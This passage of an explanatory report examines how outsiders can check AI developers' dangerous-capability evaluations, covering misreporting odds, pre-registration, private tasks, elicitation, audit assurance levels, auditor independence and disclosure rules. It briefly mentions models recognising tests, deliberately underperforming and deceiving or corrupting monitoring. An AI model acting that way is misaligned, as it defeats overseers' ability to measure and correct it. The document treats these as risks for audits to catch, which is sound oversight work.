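If a model is reported as "above threshold", the chance that it is dangerous is 71 percent with the weaker test (100 of 140 flagged models) and 82 percent with the better one (180 of 220). Elicitation therefore matters much more when a report is reassuring than when it is alarming.

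So far the example has assumed that the developer reports every result honestly. Now suppose that it uses the better test but explains away a fifth of the alarming results and reports those models as below the threshold. Or suppose that it wants attention, so it reports that a fifth of the models that passed are above the threshold.

| Test and developer | Chance of danger after "below threshold" | Chance of danger after "above threshold" |
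|---|---|---|
| Misses half, honest | 11.6% | 71% |
| Misses a tenth, honest | 2.6% | 82% |
| Misses a tenth, hides a fifth of alarming results | 6.8% | 82% |
| Misses a tenth, exaggerates a fifth of reassuring results | 2.6% | 49% |

A developer that hides alarming results makes its reassurances less reliable but leaves its warnings as reliable as before, as long as it hides true and false alarms equally often. Exaggeration has the reverse effect, so a reader who suspects a company of hype has a reason to doubt its warnings but not its reassurances.

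Newport nearly recommends ignoring everything a company says, which would leave the chance of danger at 20 percent whatever the company reported. That would make sense only if the company's statements were unrelated to its test results. Even a warning from the developer that exaggerates a fifth of the time raises the chance from 20 to 49 percent. People who complain of hype don't always notice that the same rule would also mean ignoring reassuring reports.

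The record of product claims can roughly suggest how often companies misreport their results. It can't show how many dangerous models a test misses, which depends on how the testers elicit the model's capabilities, or how likely a model was to be dangerous before the test, which depends on the model. The test may also be a poor measure of the capability it is meant to detect, as the laboratory uplift trial suggested about written biology questions.

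### Which reports need the most checking?

Reports most need checking when they place a model just below a threshold and crossing it would delay the release or require expensive safeguards. The developer then has a reason to prefer a low score, and a mistake could put a dangerous model on sale without enough protection. How close the model is to the threshold also matters a great deal. If only 1 percent of such models were dangerous to begin with, a "below threshold" result would leave only a 0.5 percent chance of danger, even from the test that misses half of dangerous models. If half of such models were dangerous, the same result would leave a 34 percent chance. Checking is also more urgent when the model shows signs of recognising tests or the report gives little detail about elicitation.

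The next priority is to check claims that a model is dangerously good at something customers or investors want, such as finding software flaws, especially when a government or a company is about to spend money because of those claims. When a developer already treats a model as dangerous and relies on safeguards to release it, outsiders should spend their time testing the safeguards. An admission that makes a company give up a launch, like OpenAI's about GPT-6.1 Astra, needs the least checking, though the model that replaces Astra needs much more.

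## What would let outsiders trust a report they cannot fully repeat?

Some dangerous-capability evaluations can't be published safely, because questions and answers about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. Others need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which developers can't give to everyone. Readers of these reports need other checks in place of unrestricted replication, and each check addresses a different weakness.

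| Weakness | Substitute |
|---|---|
| No result would clearly have counted against the model | A threshold and analysis fixed in advance |
| The model may have trained on the questions | Private tasks |
| The testers may not have tried hard enough | A full account of the elicitation |
| A low score may only reflect refusals or missing tools | Results with and without tools and safeguards |
| Outsiders can't see the evidence | Full access for a few of them |
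| Readers don't know what is missing | A list of the redactions, with reasons |

### Before and during the test

A developer whose model is close to a threshold can often choose between several reasonable ways of scoring it. Suppose there are five, and each has an even and independent chance of putting the model below the threshold. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

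If the developer had to name one method beforehand, the chance would be 50 percent. Real scoring methods tend to agree with each other, so choosing late would help the developer less than it does here, but it would still help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. A developer could still set the threshold too high, but outsiders could object before the result is in.

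Private test questions protect against contamination only while they stay private, but an outsider who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on such questions without permission. Auditors could also put marker text in the questions that would later show whether a model had trained on them. A technical solution is to run the test in a sealed environment that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in use.

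Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes like the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so at least one other qualified team should review the private tasks.

An account of elicitation should cover the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and any extra training. It is most useful if it also shows how the score changed as the testers put in more effort. A score that levels off after 100 attempts is more reassuring than one that is still rising, as Mythos Preview's was when AISI's test reached its limit. But levelling off can't rule out the possibility that a better method went untried or that the model was doing badly on purpose.

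Testing a model with and without its safeguards is a form of ablation. Suppose a model with hacking tools completes 2 percent of a set of attacks with its safeguards on and 40 percent with them off. The first score describes what an ordinary customer could do, and the second what someone who stole a copy of the model could do, or a customer during a lapse like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. If removing the tools while the safeguards are off lowered the score from 40 to 15 percent, that would suggest that better tools could raise it above 40.

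### Four levels of assurance

These methods depend on the developer's honesty unless an outsider checks that the developer followed them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving expert auditors secure access to confidential information so that they can check this. Their proposal defines four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | Length | Cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
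|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
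| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks |

They recommend the first level for all developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, but that the third might be by early 2027.

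SecureBio's pre-release testing of GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the first level. METR's assessment of Anthropic had some features of the second, such as staff interviews, but METR did not test the unreleased models. By the standards in the table, neither evaluation could have ruled out deliberate concealment.

Even an auditor who assesses a model correctly can misjudge the company. The public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use a more dangerous model internally, or the company may change a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its computing power and who decides on releases. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking new models as they appear, and monitoring day-to-day behaviour automatically. A finding would lapse when the conditions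 behind it changed.

This would make short access less of a problem, because auditors who already knew the company would not have to start from nothing before each launch. They would still need enough time with the new model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times and limited what evaluators can see.

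*Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors from organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. But the paper says openly that the cheaper audits can establish little.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want fees that don't depend on the findings, lead auditors who own no shares in the company, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Audit firms should also keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client.

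In other fields, the limit on how much of its fees a firm can get from one client is typically 10 or 15 percent. A firm that worked only for six leading developers, and charged them equally, would get 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may need to be higher in such a small industry.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, talk to staff and check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

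Such access could approach the third level of assurance. But that level also requires funding from someone other than the audited company, and Anthropic will pay Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers could hurt its other work.

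Evaluators' right to publish matters as much as who funds them, since an evaluator who sees everything but can't report a bad result does little for the public. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. An investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, far more than the estimated price of even the most thorough audit. Smaller developers might struggle to pay, and everyone faces a shortage of qualified people.

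Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but they can come under political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI safety centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House. This suggests that pooled money from developers, spent by a body that neither they nor the government controls, might be safer than relying on either developers or the government, though it doesn't show that anyone has changed a result.

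### Claims that nobody else can check

Safety claims about leading models are often harder to check than ordinary research results, even though more depends on them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion". A paper on image recognition usually comes with its code and test set, but a statement that outside testers found no worrying biological uplift almost never comes with the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

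They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to limit what authors can conclude according to who can see the evidence.

| Who can see the evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

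Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which tools and filters, and what remained uncertain. The rule for the last row of the table is the most valuable part of the proposal. It stops anyone from using a secret result to justify a release, without treating the result as false. Much of Anthropic's evidence about the pace of its research would belong in the middle row, because METR saw it and the public did not.

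The conference can enforce this only on papers submitted to it, and developers publish system cards and risk reports themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but they already release models without peer review of their system cards. The tiers would probably have more effect if auditors or regulators adopted them. The proposed confidential panel would also take at most five papers per conference cycle at first.

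The evidence for the inversion comes partly from an index on which companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, and partly from the researchers' own ratings of different kinds of claim. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with broader data. It gathers published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score and what information is missing.

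Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. A second report can matter, because scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Some of those differences could be due to chance.

About 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported scores, outsiders gave 16.6 percent of these settings on average and developers gave none. The comparison reflects poorly on developers, even though some settings may be missing because the system failed to collect them.

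These figures suggest that poor reporting is common for ordinary capability scores too. They also complicate the idea of an inversion, because developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on benchmarks where models act as agents, but for just 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. The inversion is more convincing for private tests of weapons and hacking capabilities, which a database of public results mostly can't include.

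Evaluation Cards draw on existing records, so they don't depend on companies filling in another form, as the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets do.

Outsiders who see secret tests might leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and showing different auditors different parts of the evidence. Splitting up the evidence limits what any one person could leak, but makes inconsistencies between the parts harder to notice. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose logging who saw what and barring reviewers from judging anyone they had worked with in the past five years. The five-year rule protects independence but shrinks an already small pool of experts.

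Developers can also use security as an excuse. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. They want the full report to go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to go to the public. Reviewers should be free to list what is missing, as METR did, and to say whether the omissions make a model look more or less dangerous. Otherwise readers don't know which way to adjust their view.

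### What companies have promised and what the law requires

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

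In early December the companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

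The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are in place. The accord asks the auditors to assess whether a company's controls work. This could include its monitoring of dangerous capabilities, but the accord doesn't clearly require the auditors to repeat any test. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't require outsiders to run these evaluations. But companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones.

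California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Kalkar and colleagues describe two newer Californian measures. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that verify AI systems, though no developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.
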